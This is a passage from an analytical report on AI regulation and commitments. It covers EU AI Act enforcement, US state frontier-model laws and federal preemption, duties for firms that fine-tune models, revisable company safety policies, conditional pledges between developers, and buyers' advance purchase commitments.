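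The chance of enforcement is hard to judge so far. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available if these fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response.

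It has limited capacity to check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### State laws in the United States

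California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois had enacted its law, SB 315, by October 2026.

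These laws bind large developers but not deployers, so they resemble a safety floor on the developer. In the formal models, however, the regulator chooses the floor, while California requires a large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It therefore risks much more by secretly breaking a published promise than by openly replacing it with a weaker one.

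Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before those duties took effect. The new law, which the governor signed in May 2026, is based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new law removes many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill for large developers died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

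Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but states could still have regulated deployers. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She hadn't published the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

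If Congress could cancel stricter state rules, a developer might wait before spending money to meet them. Under Trahan's outline, federal law could only add to those rules, so complying early would be a safer investment. States could still weaken their own laws, as Colorado did.

A proposal to freeze state laws for three years has met similar objections. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A law that is hard to change gives firms certainty, but it keeps mistakes in place while the technology changes.

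### Rules for firms that modify models

The EU's threshold exempts most fine-tuning, so a developer's customers can later create a gap in what its legal duties cover. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung consider three ways to close it.

Governments could regulate the firms that modify models, for instance by requiring tests for dangerous new abilities or forbidding fine-tuning on data about chemical weapons. A regulator could then act directly against the firm that created the danger.

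The main objection is the number of firms. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 in 2023. Compliance would cost small firms the most relative to their size, and a firm that reaches a model only through the developer's servers may be unable to find or fix the model's faults.

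Alternatively, governments could require developers to prepare for what their customers will do. Developers might check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning or leave a margin in their risk assessments. That margin might need to be wide, because in research that Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

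No developer can foresee every modification, and most controls stop working once anyone can download the model. Developers might also forbid useful changes or store customers' conversations as proof of monitoring. A company could escape rules that applied only to developers by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

The lightest option is to clarify existing liability law and publish voluntary guidance. Courts respond to harm that has happened, so they are less likely to burden firms over speculative risks. But injured people may struggle to prove that a particular firm was careless, and small firms may ignore the guidance.

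Williams, Schuett and Anderljung favour issuing guidance now and requiring developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add duties for deployers only if modified models caused enough harm despite these measures, and they found surprisingly few verified cases of harm so far. The deployer duties would apply to a firm that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show that the risk was under control.

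This test would catch deliberate tampering more easily than accidents. A company that fine-tuned a medical model and never retested it might have no reason to think anything was wrong, so the rule could discourage companies from looking for problems. Requiring a basic retest after fine-tuning would remove the benefit of not looking. Reed and colleagues argue more generally that putting the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

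### Policies that a company can rewrite

Developers also publish their own commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

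The original pledge was public, but Anthropic could easily reverse it. No customer or regulator had to agree, and a rival that had slowed down because it expected Anthropic to pause could not claim compensation.

The pledge would also have been hardest to keep when it mattered most, because a developer loses little by pausing when its rivals are far behind and a lot when they are close. Under the new condition, a developer in a close race keeps going. If every developer adopted this condition, none would pause in a race without a clear leader.

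The original pledge may still have been sincere. A company can mean a promise and later find that keeping it costs more than expected. Other firms should therefore ask both what the company intends today and what would happen to it if it changed its mind.

A developer could make its policy firmer by writing the safeguards into its contracts, so that a deployer could claim damages if the developer dropped them. It could also promise a year's notice before weakening them. That would give the deployer time to add its own checks or find another model, though it wouldn't prevent the change.

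### Pledges that depend on a rival

A promise between rivals can work differently from one between a supplier and its customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, two developers are deciding whether to admit outside evaluators. A developer that admits them loses 2 through delays and lost secrecy, but both developers gain 1.5 each because this prevents scandals that would hurt them both.

| | Rival admits evaluators | Rival refuses |
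|---|---|---|
| Developer admits evaluators | 1 and 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Developer refuses | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

If the developer commits unconditionally to admitting evaluators, the rival earns 1.5 by refusing them and 1 by admitting them, so it refuses. If the developer promises to admit evaluators only when the rival does, the rival earns 1 by admitting them and 0 by refusing, so it admits them. The developer's ability to withdraw makes the commitment more effective here, provided that the developer can see whether the rival has admitted evaluators.

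In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company committed unilaterally and unconditionally to having outside evaluators embedded in its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

In the example, OpenAI would have earned more by refusing. It may expect larger benefits than the table shows, such as customers who prefer evaluated models, or it may think that a pledge requires little of it until the evaluators arrive. A matching pledge can still strengthen the original one. If Anthropic believes that OpenAI will keep its evaluators only as long as Anthropic does, dropping its own would reduce Anthropic's payoff from 1 to 0.

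Both companies are developers, so their pledges don't establish whether developers or deployers commit first. A deployer would benefit directly only if it could see the evaluators' findings in time to adjust its own safety work.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories supply both chips and models.

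A pledge is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill, so a pledge is a weak basis for a deployer's plans.

### Buyers who commit first

A buyer can give developers a stronger reason to meet its conditions by promising to pay if they do. In the earlier hold-up example, a developer refused to spend $4 million on work worth $6 million to one deployer, because it expected only $3 million in return. Suppose the deployer promises in advance to pay $5 million for a model that passes an agreed test. If the developer does the work and the model passes, each gains $1 million.

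Once the developer has spent its money, though, the deployer could save $2 million by reopening the deal and paying only $3 million. The promise therefore needs a penalty of more than $2 million, or a deposit with a third party. The choice of test matters just as much, since the developer will aim to pass it and may neglect faults it doesn't measure.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a binding promise like this, committing $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that joined received extra money for early doses and agreed to a price limit on later ones. Kremer, Levin and Snyder examine the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). The vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the money did more to expand production than to start new research. A similar promise for AI would probably work best for a fault that developers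 already know how to reduce, such as dosage errors.

Ordinary purchase conditions are easier to adopt and to abandon. In 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-18, which set rules for how federal agencies buy AI. In April 2025, after a change of president, it replaced those rules with memorandum M-25-22. A developer that had started training a model to meet the original rules could have seen them replaced before the model was ready to sell.

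States may nevertheless come to rely more on purchasing. The FRONTIER Act's original text would have stopped them from putting certain new duties on developers, but it did not restrict state procurement. A state could still have refused to buy a notes assistant for its hospitals unless the seller supplied the developer's test results. The seller would then have had to get those results from the developer or lose the sale.
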